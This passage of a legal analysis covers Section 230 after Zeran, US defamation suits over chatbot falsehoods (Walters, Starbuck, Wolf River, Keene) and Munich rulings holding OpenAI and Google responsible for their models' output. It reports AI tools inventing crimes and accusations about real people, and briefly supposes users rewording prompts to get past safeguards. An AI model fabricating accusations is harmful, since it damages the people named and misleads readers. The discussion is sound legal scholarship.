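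The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, applied the rule again in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). The case arose from Dylann Roof's 2015 murder of nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The murdered pastor's daughter, who had been in the building, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had fed Roof white supremacist material and suggested extremist groups to him. A divided panel quoted the sentence from *Zeran* about any cause of action and dismissed her product liability and negligence claims. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in October 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

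### The courts that broke away

Judges had doubts about *Zeran* long before they acted on them. A California appeal court refused to follow it and held that distributor liability had survived. The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* in 2006. The justices admitted that blanket immunity had "disturbing implications", but thought the statute's terms required it and left any change to Congress.

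In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas attached a statement to the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Malwarebytes v. Enigma*, a dispute between two software companies. He argued that lower courts, starting with *Zeran*, had given platforms an immunity that the text of Section 230 did not support. In his view, distributors should be liable for unlawful content they knowingly distribute, and a claim that a product is defectively designed does not treat anyone as a publisher. The Texas Supreme Court considered this nonbinding statement in 2021, in a case about teenagers whom traffickers had found through Facebook. It still dismissed the negligence and product claims because federal courts had long been unanimous in reading Section 230 more broadly, but it let a claim under a state trafficking statute proceed.

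The break from *Zeran* came in suits about product design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a car crash that killed three young men, blaming a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because the danger came from the feature itself, not from anything another user had posted. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit went further. TikTok had recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The Supreme Court had recently accepted technology companies' argument that their selection of posts can be their own expression, protected by the First Amendment. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendation was therefore its own speech, and that Section 230 protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. TikTok abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court, according to *Section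 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

Juries in California and New Mexico have since awarded a total of over $381 million in two cases, which the plaintiffs won by attacking how the platforms were built (Jones 2026, *Jury Verdicts Against Meta, Google Tee up Fight Over Tech Liability Shield*). Meta has asked the Los Angeles judge to set aside the California verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other users' posts, not to the platform (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*).

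In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from suit, so a company may have to face discovery and even a trial before it can appeal on this ground. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a running commentary that favours the statute, object that the judges dismissed many of the court's own earlier rulings as loose wording or dicta.

Some courts have departed from *Zeran*, but whether a platform can be held liable for its recommendations still depends on where the victim sues. In October 2025, a Delaware trial court ruled that Section 230 barred a family's claims over a child's assault by a man she had met online, whether framed as negligence or design defect, according to the post *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a divided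 New York Appellate Division reversed the trial judge and dismissed the suits over a racist gunman's murder of ten people at a Buffalo supermarket. New York's highest court took up the case, and the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) is a brief to that court.

### The share of the case and the share of the statute

Much of the immunity would exist without *Zeran*. On any reading of Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher of a user's libel it doesn't know about. Some lawyers also read the statute broadly from the start. In 1996, before the Fourth Circuit ruled, Ballon argued that it blocked many kinds of claims besides defamation.

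*Zeran* added the rule that notice makes no difference to a host's immunity, though Congress could easily have accepted the opposite rule. In 1998 it adopted something close to Zeran's own position for copyright, where a host keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material once the owner complains. The European Union took a similar approach to illegal content in general in 2000. Hosts there do delete some lawful posts to be safe, as the Fourth Circuit feared, but the burden has not proved impossible. If another court had ruled first, American law might well have developed the same way. *Zeran* also supplied the "any cause of action" formula, which judges applied in fields of law that Zeran's lawyers had not argued about.

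In the terrorism suits, the formula probably changed fewer results than its critics suppose. The court in *M.P.* said it would have dismissed the claims even without Section 230, because the complaint did not plausibly show that Facebook had caused the murders. The Gonzalez family would have lost under *Taamneh*. The larger effect was that Section 230 ended these suits at the complaint stage, so nobody obtained the companies' internal records, and courts spent two decades without working out when a platform should foresee violence. That is the main question in many suits against AI developers, and judges have less law on it than they otherwise would.

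Congress also bears some of the responsibility. It could have amended the statute in any year since 1997, but its one large change, in 2018, concerned sex trafficking. The Zeran court chose between two plausible readings, and Congress's inaction then made that choice hard to undo.

### Whether a model's output comes from "another"

Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information that someone else provided. For generative AI, this raises the question of whose speech a model's output is (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

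Advocates of immunity point out that a model learns from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. The statute expressly covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a chatbot that summarises web pages does something similar. Courts have also long protected providers of "neutral tools" that users misuse.

The argument against it relies on the definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. The company that runs the model almost certainly had some part in composing the sentence. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that Congress meant to protect intermediaries that carry other people's messages. In the example of the nurse whom a tenant-screening chatbot falsely calls a thief, no other person made the accusation, so the screening company was not passing on anyone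 else's message. It would have a far better defence if the chatbot had merely quoted a web page that accused her.

The second argument is stronger and has had influential sympathisers. At the *Gonzalez* hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program writing poetry or polemics goes beyond choosing and digesting content, and so falls outside the statute. His remark was not part of a judicial opinion, so it is not even dictum. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take the same position on invented accusations in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026).

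The closest ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Victims of a share fraud sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram advertisements that had lured them into chat groups promoting a nearly worthless Chinese stock. They alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's generative AI tool to write and vary the advertisements. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week and it produced new lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He wrote that the fraudsters had supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

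On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit by financial professionals whose likenesses had appeared in similar advertisements. These plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that the fraudsters alone had created them. The two rulings drew the line between distributing a falsehood and writing one, roughly where the statute's text draws it.

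In *Bouck*, Meta also argued that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Judge Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and so could not plead ignorance. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, finds this reasoning superficial, since automated screening is now common and the judge did not explain when a machine's detection counts as a person's knowledge. The same problem would arise if a developer's monitoring system flagged a user who was planning an attack and no employee read the alert.

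*Bouck* is a weak precedent. It is a trial judge's ruling on a complaint, and the case was later dismissed on other grounds. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to write the false advertisements. Meta argued that this allegation made theirs a securities fraud claim, which federal law does not let them bring in this form under state law, and Seeborg dismissed the case on that ground in June 2026. No appeal court has decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, and Congress has not settled the question either. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove Section 230's protection from claims over generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a formal vote.

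If the reasoning in *Bouck* holds, Section 230 will do little to protect a developer from liability after a catastrophe. A chatbot that repeats a published nerve agent recipe word for word might still count as passing on someone else's information. But a chatbot that corrects the recipe or fills in missing steps has created information, and a criminal could not have found that help with a search engine. A model that breaks into a bank's computers raises no question of publishing.

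AI companies seem to have little confidence in a Section 230 defence. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports two arguments, that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn anyone. When the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false accusations by its chatbots, Google's motion to dismiss rested on damages, publication and actual malice, so the Delaware Superior Court decided it under ordinary defamation law in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

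## Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google: false statements by chatbots

If Section 230 does not protect an AI company, a person its chatbot falsely accuses can sue under ordinary defamation law. The plaintiff has to show that the company published a false statement of fact to someone else, that it was at fault, and usually that the statement caused harm. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, while Google failed to get *Starbuck v. Google* dismissed in July 2026. The results do not contradict each other, because the judges ruled at different stages of a lawsuit. Neither judge decided whether a company speaks through its chatbot.

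### An accusation that its reader did not believe

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint in a lawsuit about gun rights and asked for a summary. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in question, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary that named Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, as a defendant accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. The lawsuit was real, but Walters was not a party to it and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had a copy of the actual complaint, knew within about ninety minutes that the summary was false.

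Walters sued OpenAI for defaming him to Riehl. OpenAI filed three motions to dismiss, as Walters recounted in a brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025) in Georgia. The court denied the last in January 2024, and its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. After the two sides gathered evidence, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025, on three independent grounds: the summary had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could recover no damages.

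Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Judge Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", had just learned that it could not open the document, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. He had also received general warnings. In a court filing, OpenAI quoted the line below the box where users type: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Judge Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl had not believed the accusation.

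Lawyers disagree about how much this result depended on the warnings. The law firm Benesch reads the ruling as saying that OpenAI's disclaimer effectively refuted any claim that ChatGPT was asserting facts. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers are enough, lawsuits of this kind are pointless, because every large chatbot carries one. Another law firm, Quinn Emanuel, calls the grounds narrow in its memorandum *Defamation in the AI Era* and lists the other facts that the judge emphasised, including Riehl's copy of the complaint. The narrow reading fits the judge's wording better, since she wrote of "a reasonable user like Riehl". On that reading, the ruling would not cover a landlord who asks a tenant-screening chatbot about a nurse, has no court record to compare with the answer, and believes it.

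Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was negligent because a prudent person would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people. According to the ABA Journal, Judge Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, OpenAI would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay for every error no matter how careful it had been. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and evidence that OpenAI had done less, but he offered neither.

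Walters also had to prove actual malice because Judge Cason classed him as a public figure, whose programme draws 1.2 million listeners for each fifteen-minute segment. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular summary would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters called no expert in response. Goldman objects to measuring companies against industry practice because OpenAI is so large that it largely sets its own standard, which smaller companies may be unable to afford to meet.

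Walters admitted under questioning that he had lost nothing and had not been harmed. That was part of the reason he could not get presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. OpenAI could therefore have won on damages alone, even if Riehl had believed the false statements.

OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2025) called the Walters ruling "precedent-setting". It binds no other court, but six months later the same firm cited it when defending Google in Delaware. A law firm that defends several AI companies has as much reason to care about the rule as any repeat player.

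### Why Starbuck's case went ahead

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained to Google in December 2023, after its chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for about two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In the summer of 2025 he sent two written complaints, which Google's legal department received. His lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made after that, between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included invented accounts of sexual assault accusations, participation in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and a shooting. Google did not contend that any of the statements was true.

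Starbuck asked for $15 million. A Google spokesperson replied that the issues mostly concerned Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023" (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*). In court, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone misled by them (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

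In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on July 24, 2026. Such motions are hard to win in Delaware, where a claim survives if the plaintiff could conceivably succeed, a lower bar than the federal requirement that the claim be plausible. Judge Adams repeatedly used the word "possible" and said expressly that she was not endorsing Starbuck's allegations.

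Footnote 60 of the opinion limits the ruling further. Google assumed for the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", so the judge analysed the remaining issues "without casting any position on the viability of Starbuck's claims". More than twenty of the opinion's 35 pages deal with publication, malice and damages, but a lawyer who cites it to prove that a company is liable for its chatbot's falsehoods will be relying on a point Google never disputed. Google gave up little by assuming this, and it avoided an early ruling against it on the question that matters most to the industry.

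Google relied on *Walters* both to show that nobody would have taken the outputs as fact and to show that it lacked actual malice. Judge Adams distinguished the case on several points:

- Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed a defamatory statement. It is enough that a third party would understand it as defamatory, so Riehl's disbelief would not have decided the case there.
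- Judge Cason knew what Riehl had seen because both sides had already gathered evidence. Judge Adams had only a complaint, which did not mention any disclaimer, and she refused to assume what Google's warnings said or which users had seen them.
- Walters argued that OpenAI knew its chatbot made mistakes in general. Starbuck alleged that Google had built its AI to defame him, and that it had received his complaints before the statements in question.

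The first of these is a difference between Delaware and Georgia law. The second concerns only timing, which makes the rulings easier to reconcile, because the Georgia court had also refused to dismiss Walters's case before the evidence came in. Starbuck could still lose at summary judgment, as Walters did.

### The chatbot's evidence against its maker

Starbuck needed to allege that someone else had received the statements. He alleged that Google's AI had said it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google objected that he could not accuse the AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this figure.

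Judge Adams let Starbuck rely on the AI's figure of 2.8 million users. She thought it at least possible that the AI tracked its users, had counted them correctly, and had produced the number without manipulation by Starbuck. She therefore inferred that some of those people had received the 22 statements. Starbuck also said that two people had approached him about accusations they got from Google's AI. This was a simpler argument, because publication of those accusations did not depend on the 2.8 million figure.

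The chatbot may well have invented this figure too. A chatbot generates answers about its own activity the same way as any other answer, and it does not normally have access to other people's conversations. Google's records are a far better source, and Starbuck can now request them in discovery.

Starbuck also alleged that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. The judge called the theory sensational but would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately. An employee's admission usually counts against a company because the employee has authority to speak for it or knows its business from the inside. The judge did not decide whether a chatbot can make such an admission. For now, she treated the AI's answer as an allegation that could support actual malice and that the parties could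 re-examine after discovery.

This is generous to Starbuck, probably too generous to be a useful guide outside Delaware's pleading rules. A user can often get a chatbot to generate a confession to almost anything by asking leading questions. If courts treated such confessions as genuine evidence, anyone injured by an AI system could use leading questions to produce evidence against its developer.

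### Bringing knowledge home to a person

When a plaintiff must prove that a company acted with actual malice, that state of mind must be "brought home" to the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, in which the newspaper's own files held stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove the *Times* knew the advertisement was false, because the staff responsible for printing it had not checked the files.

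That reasoning creates a problem when a model writes the statement. Correct information about Starbuck may have been in the model's training data, but that does not prove Google's employees knew the statements were false, just as the files did not prove what the newspaper's employees knew. No employee read the statements before users did. Quinn Emanuel considers it implausible that a model which predicts the next word "knew" whether the word was true. A company also cannot know what its model will write in reply to a prompt it has not seen.

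Courts also infer actual malice from circumstances, and some of these inferences don't hold for a model. A reporter who makes up a source knows it is false, but a model can fabricate one without anyone at the company knowing. Judge Adams counted the alleged fabrication of sources by Google's AI in Starbuck's favour, citing cases about human writers.

Starbuck's complaints to Google offer a better way to prove knowledge. A person libelled by a newspaper usually complains after the paper is printed, too late to show what the editors knew when they published. A chatbot generates a new answer each time someone asks, so a complaint about one answer can show what the company knew before the chatbot gave later ones. Google argued that Starbuck had written to its lawyers, not to the engineers in charge of the outputs. Judge Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing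 the outputs, particularly since managing an AI tool is "certainly a team effort". She also pointed to the lack of case law on how the rule applies to an AI system.

Starbuck's complaints to Google may still prove little. They were not before the court, so it could not tell which falsehoods they described. Google received both before the first of the 22 statements, so they could have identified those falsehoods only if its AI was already making them. Google would not learn from a complaint about invented assault accusations that its AI would later invent a shooting. Google also said that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but the judge found no authority requiring him to do so at this stage. Later he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

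### Plaintiffs with better claims

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence that it lost customers because of a false statement. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts late in 2024. Former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but there was no such lawsuit. Wolf River blames Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, and says that the sources listed beside the false statement did not support it.

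When Walters sued, Eugene Volokh explained on The Volokh Conspiracy that liability for speech on matters of public concern generally requires proof of actual malice or, if the plaintiff is a private figure, proof of both negligence and actual losses. Wolf River can try the second route, and its customers read the statement as fact and acted on it. The company claims between $110 million and $210 million, though the cancellations it has documented total hundreds of thousands of dollars.

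Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. The case moved to federal court, which sent it back in January 2026, and Quinn Emanuel later described it as still pre-trial. A ruling on the merits would give much more guidance on negligence than *Walters* does, because it would involve a plaintiff with real losses and non-expert readers.

In Illinois, part of James Keene's suit against Google has already survived a motion to dismiss in federal court, where the pleading standard is stricter than Delaware's. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that AI Overviews allegedly described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued in a brief covered by Mealey's *Google* (2026) that, given the disclaimers, ordinary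 users would not believe that its overviews conveyed facts. Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

Keene has to prove actual malice, and like Starbuck he relies on notice. He says he complained in May 2025 and that Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. In an amended complaint of October 14, 2026, he alleges that new false statements kept appearing until late September, including one that called him a former drug "kingpin". If he can prove the apology, he will have evidence that somebody at Google knew about the original error, but he would still need to connect that person's knowledge to the later statements. The later errors could mean that Google ignored the problem or that its attempt to fix it failed.

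Two suits described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) concern AI tools that allegedly exaggerated a real accusation rather than inventing one. In June 2026 Volokh counted them as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in US courts. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X because their tools allegedly stated that a federal court had found he committed securities fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. Newspapers regularly face this sort of claim. The companies can point to real documents that their tools summarised badly, whereas nobody had ever accused Wolf River of anything.

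Other cases ended without a ruling on the merits. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta, alleging that it failed to correct false statements by its AI linking him to the January 6 riot and Holocaust denial, despite his repeated complaints. Meta settled in August 2025 and reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias. The law firm Quinn Emanuel thinks that giving Meta notice of the errors may have strengthened his case, but because of the settlement, no court ruled on that question. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. In October 2024 a court sent his claim to arbitration, a private process that sets no precedent.

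### Whether a company speaks through its model

OpenAI's terms of use described ChatGPT as a tool for generating "draft language" and made users take "ultimate responsibility for the content being published". On this view, the chatbot's answer is a draft that remains unpublished until the user publishes it. Walters's lawyers, however, wrote that OpenAI had defamed him while "acting via ChatGPT". Judge Cason compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher, but none of her three grounds depended on who had published the summary.

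The draft theory fits badly with defamation law, where publication requires only one reader other than the person defamed. If the company is the speaker, it publishes when the answer appears on the user's screen. The theory works better when the user asks for the falsehood, as a landlord would if he requested a fake news report about the nurse. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI also suggested that outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be statements of fact. But how a sentence was produced does not determine how people understand it, and Wolf River's customers apparently took what they read as fact.

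In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh argues that AI companies should be liable for some of their chatbots' false statements. He reasons that people can reasonably take a chatbot's answer as a factual claim despite a general warning, much as a newspaper could not avoid libel suits by printing a notice that its stories may be wrong. Under his proposal, public figures could sue if a company knew that its model made a particular false claim about them and did not take reasonable steps to block it. Private figures with provable losses could sue if the company designed the system negligently.

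Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), prefers product liability because she thinks the fault rules of defamation law were made for human publishers. A court would then examine the product's design instead of searching for an employee who knew about the statement. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley consider false accusations alongside instructions for building a bomb. They oppose blanket immunity but find many obstacles to holding a developer liable, and expect the results to depend heavily on a system's technical details.

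These scholars disagree more about whose fault counts than about who publishes. Defamation law has long held newspapers responsible for letters and advertisements that their staff did not write, so the lack of a human author is not a strong reason to say that nobody published a chatbot's answer. But it does make it harder to show that anyone acted with actual malice. A court could treat the answer as Google's publication and still rule for Google because no responsible employee knew it was false.

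### Warnings and notice in graver cases

A warning can prevent defamation because a false accusation harms someone's reputation only if other people believe it. A warning does not prevent harm from a computer worm or a pathogen in the same way. The victims of a worm never see the disclaimer below ChatGPT's text box, and the criminal who asked for the worm wants the output to be accurate. If an engineer at a chemical plant followed a chatbot's mistaken advice and caused an explosion, the chatbot's developer could argue more plausibly that the engineer had been told to check, but the neighbours who died would have received no warning. The danger is that lawyers will reduce *Walters* to a rule that a disclaimer makes the user responsible, and that judges will apply this rule even when the victims never used the product.

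Judge Cason's reasoning on negligence could apply more easily to graver harms. A developer whose safeguards failed could argue that knowing they sometimes fail is not negligence, and that its precautions matched or exceeded those of its competitors. The first argument is sound as far as it goes, since otherwise a developer would be strictly liable for every failure. The second could do more damage, because all the leading developers might be taking too few precautions. However, Walters lost on negligence largely because he brought no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and the families of fifty dead people would almost certainly hire experts to provide it.

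Notice may be the most useful idea in *Starbuck* for more serious cases. Suppose an outside researcher tells a developer that a particular prompt gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer does nothing, and a year later somebody uses the prompt. The researcher's warning would help prove negligence because it made the harm foreseeable, and the victims would not have to show actual malice. According to ASIS International (2026), Google similarly left false statements uncorrected after a cease-and-desist letter in a German case about AI Overviews.

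The requirement to prove that a particular person had the relevant knowledge could still cause difficulty where a statute or a claim for punitive damages requires proof that the company knew something. If only an employee's knowledge counts, a company that lets software handle its safety reports may be better off than one whose staff read them. *Stratton Oakmont* gave online services a similar incentive not to monitor users' posts. Courts could avoid this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as they do in some other fields, but neither chatbot ruling decided the point. Copyright has its own rules on knowledge, which the Supreme Court addressed in *Cox v. Sony*.

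No other court has to follow either decision. Another judge in Gwinnett County could hold that a disclaimer gives no protection. A Delaware judge could hold that AI output cannot be defamatory, and this would not contradict Judge Adams, who left that question open. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she had "punted" on the new issues. If Starbuck's case continues, discovery should reveal who at Google received his complaints and what they could have done about the chatbot. Google can avoid a ruling on that evidence by settling, as Meta did.

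## Two Munich judgments that treat output as the company's own act

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI itself copied the song lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced, and in May 2026 it held that Google itself made the accusations in an AI Overview. The American judges in *Walters* and *Starbuck* left open whether an AI system's output is the company's own act. Both Munich judgments are first-instance rulings that bind only the parties, so their influence depends on whether other judges find them convincing.

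### Nine songs and a few plain questions

GEMA, which manages music rights for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich regional court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for a song's lyrics and then who had written them, or for the chorus and then the verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words came from the model. In some tests the lawyers used a custom version of the chatbot, whose instructions described it as an expert that knew every lyric and could reproduce it in full.

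ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word and then invented a verse. The court held that invented lines make no difference if the original ones are still recognisable. It also held that the model itself contained unlawful copies, because it had memorised the lyrics in its parameters.

OpenAI argued that users were responsible for any infringement in the outputs. German law determines who made a copy by using the criminal-law test, under which the perpetrator is the person who controls the act. The court found that OpenAI had this control because it had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them, designed the architecture and run the service, while the prompts specified no content. A user who merely triggers the copying with a prompt is not the copier.

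The court distinguished ChatGPT from online services that record radio broadcasts on a customer's instructions. German law treats the customer of such a service as the maker of the copy. The service records whatever the customer picks, but OpenAI had determined what its models contained.

If the court had treated the user as the actor, it might have found no infringement. German law allows individuals to make some copies for private use, but companies can't rely on this exception. A fan who asked ChatGPT for a lyric might therefore have copied it lawfully, and GEMA would have needed another basis for suing OpenAI.

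GEMA also complained that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public, which is governed by EU law. OpenAI wanted to be treated like search engines and platforms, which courts applying EU law hold liable only under extra conditions, such as a central role in the infringement and deliberate conduct. The court replied that these conditions exist to extend liability to people who did not infringe directly, and that OpenAI was trying to use them to escape liability for its own act. It added that OpenAI would have met the conditions for liability anyway.

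### What it takes to provoke an output

The court left developers one way to avoid liability. It said the operator might lose control of the act to a user who "provokes" the output, but it did not define provocation because GEMA's prompts were so simple.

The same chamber, or panel of judges, had to say more in *GEMA v. Suno*, decided on July 31, 2026. Suno runs a music generator. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted it with a song's complete original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", and GEMA took the most blatant results to court.

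The judges still attributed the outputs to Suno because the prompts left the melody, harmony and rhythm for the model to determine. They reasoned that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the result, and contrasted this with a user who keeps altering the input to direct the output.

This distinction will be harder to apply to dangerous information. Suppose a man spends a week rewording his requests until a model explains how to make a nerve agent. If provoking an output means working to get past the safeguards, he has taken control, and the developer is not the perpetrator. If it means supplying the content, he has not provoked the output, because the recipe came from the model. The *Suno* judgment contains support for both readings. The first reading would excuse the developer in the cases of deliberate misuse that people worry about most.

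The chamber also remarked that American law would make Suno a direct infringer for its "material contribution" to the outputs. This was an aside in a discussion of whether Suno's training in the United States was fair use, since German law governed the outputs. American courts may well disagree, because they look for volitional conduct for direct infringement and usually discuss material contribution under secondary liability.

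### The publisher and the scam

In January 2026 a Google search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview linked the publisher to subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid and frequent changes of name, and it advised readers on what to do. It had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

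The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview appeared on February 10. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

LG München I (2026) had to decide whether Google was a direct or an indirect infringer. Under German law, a direct infringer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect infringer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes. Search engines usually count as indirect infringers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that they need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation, because people cannot use the internet without search engines, and search engines cannot vet every page. In 2013 the same court had treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own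 content, but it generally required notice there too.

The Munich court held that Google was a direct infringer. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* picks out the three main reasons:

- **The overview used its own words.** It answered the question, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice, which goes beyond listing links. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
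- **It contained claims found in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious companies.
- **The victims would otherwise have no adequate remedy.** They could not sue the linked websites over accusations those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a falsehood that took some checking to expose.

The court also thought that Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on, and that people didn't need AI summaries to use the internet. Google therefore lost both the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies hosting other people's content and the notice rule for search engines. The American judge in *Bouck v. Meta* used similar reasoning when he held that fraudsters had inspired the advertisements but Meta's tool had written them.

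In a more cautious passage, the court said that one might consider requiring Google to check a statement only after a complaint. It did not need to decide this, because the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. An appeal court could therefore uphold the result but limit the rule to companies that ignore complaints. The ruling would then be much closer to *Starbuck*, where notice was also central.

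### Readers who could have checked

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a newspaper liable for a false headline that people can understand on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. Like such a headline, the overview was complete in itself, and it gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI had warned the reader, who also had the real document.

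Free speech did not protect Google either. The court classed the main accusation, that the publisher was known for dubious practices, as an opinion, and the German constitution protects even harsh and unreasonable opinions. But the court gave this one little weight because an algorithm had generated it and it expressed no person's conviction. The court regarded AI Overviews mainly as a business activity. The accusation also rested on false factual claims, which would have weakened a human author's defence too.

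So the overview counted as Google's own statement for liability purposes, but hardly as its own opinion for free speech purposes. Google could fairly complain that it gets the burdens of authorship without the benefits, but the two findings are compatible, since a company can be responsible for its machine's output even if nobody at the company believes that output.

Google won on two points. The publisher had not shown that it didn't work with a certain debt collector, and another statement the publisher objected to appeared in neither overview. But Google had to show that the more damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

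### Berlin's opposite answer

Four days later a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application against the same product. The company objected that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, answered requests for "scent twins" of its brands by naming cheaper imitations and linking to the sellers. Under EU trade mark law, a company uses a mark only if it actively controls the use and the mark forms part of its own commercial communication. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google does not steer the content of the AI text and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

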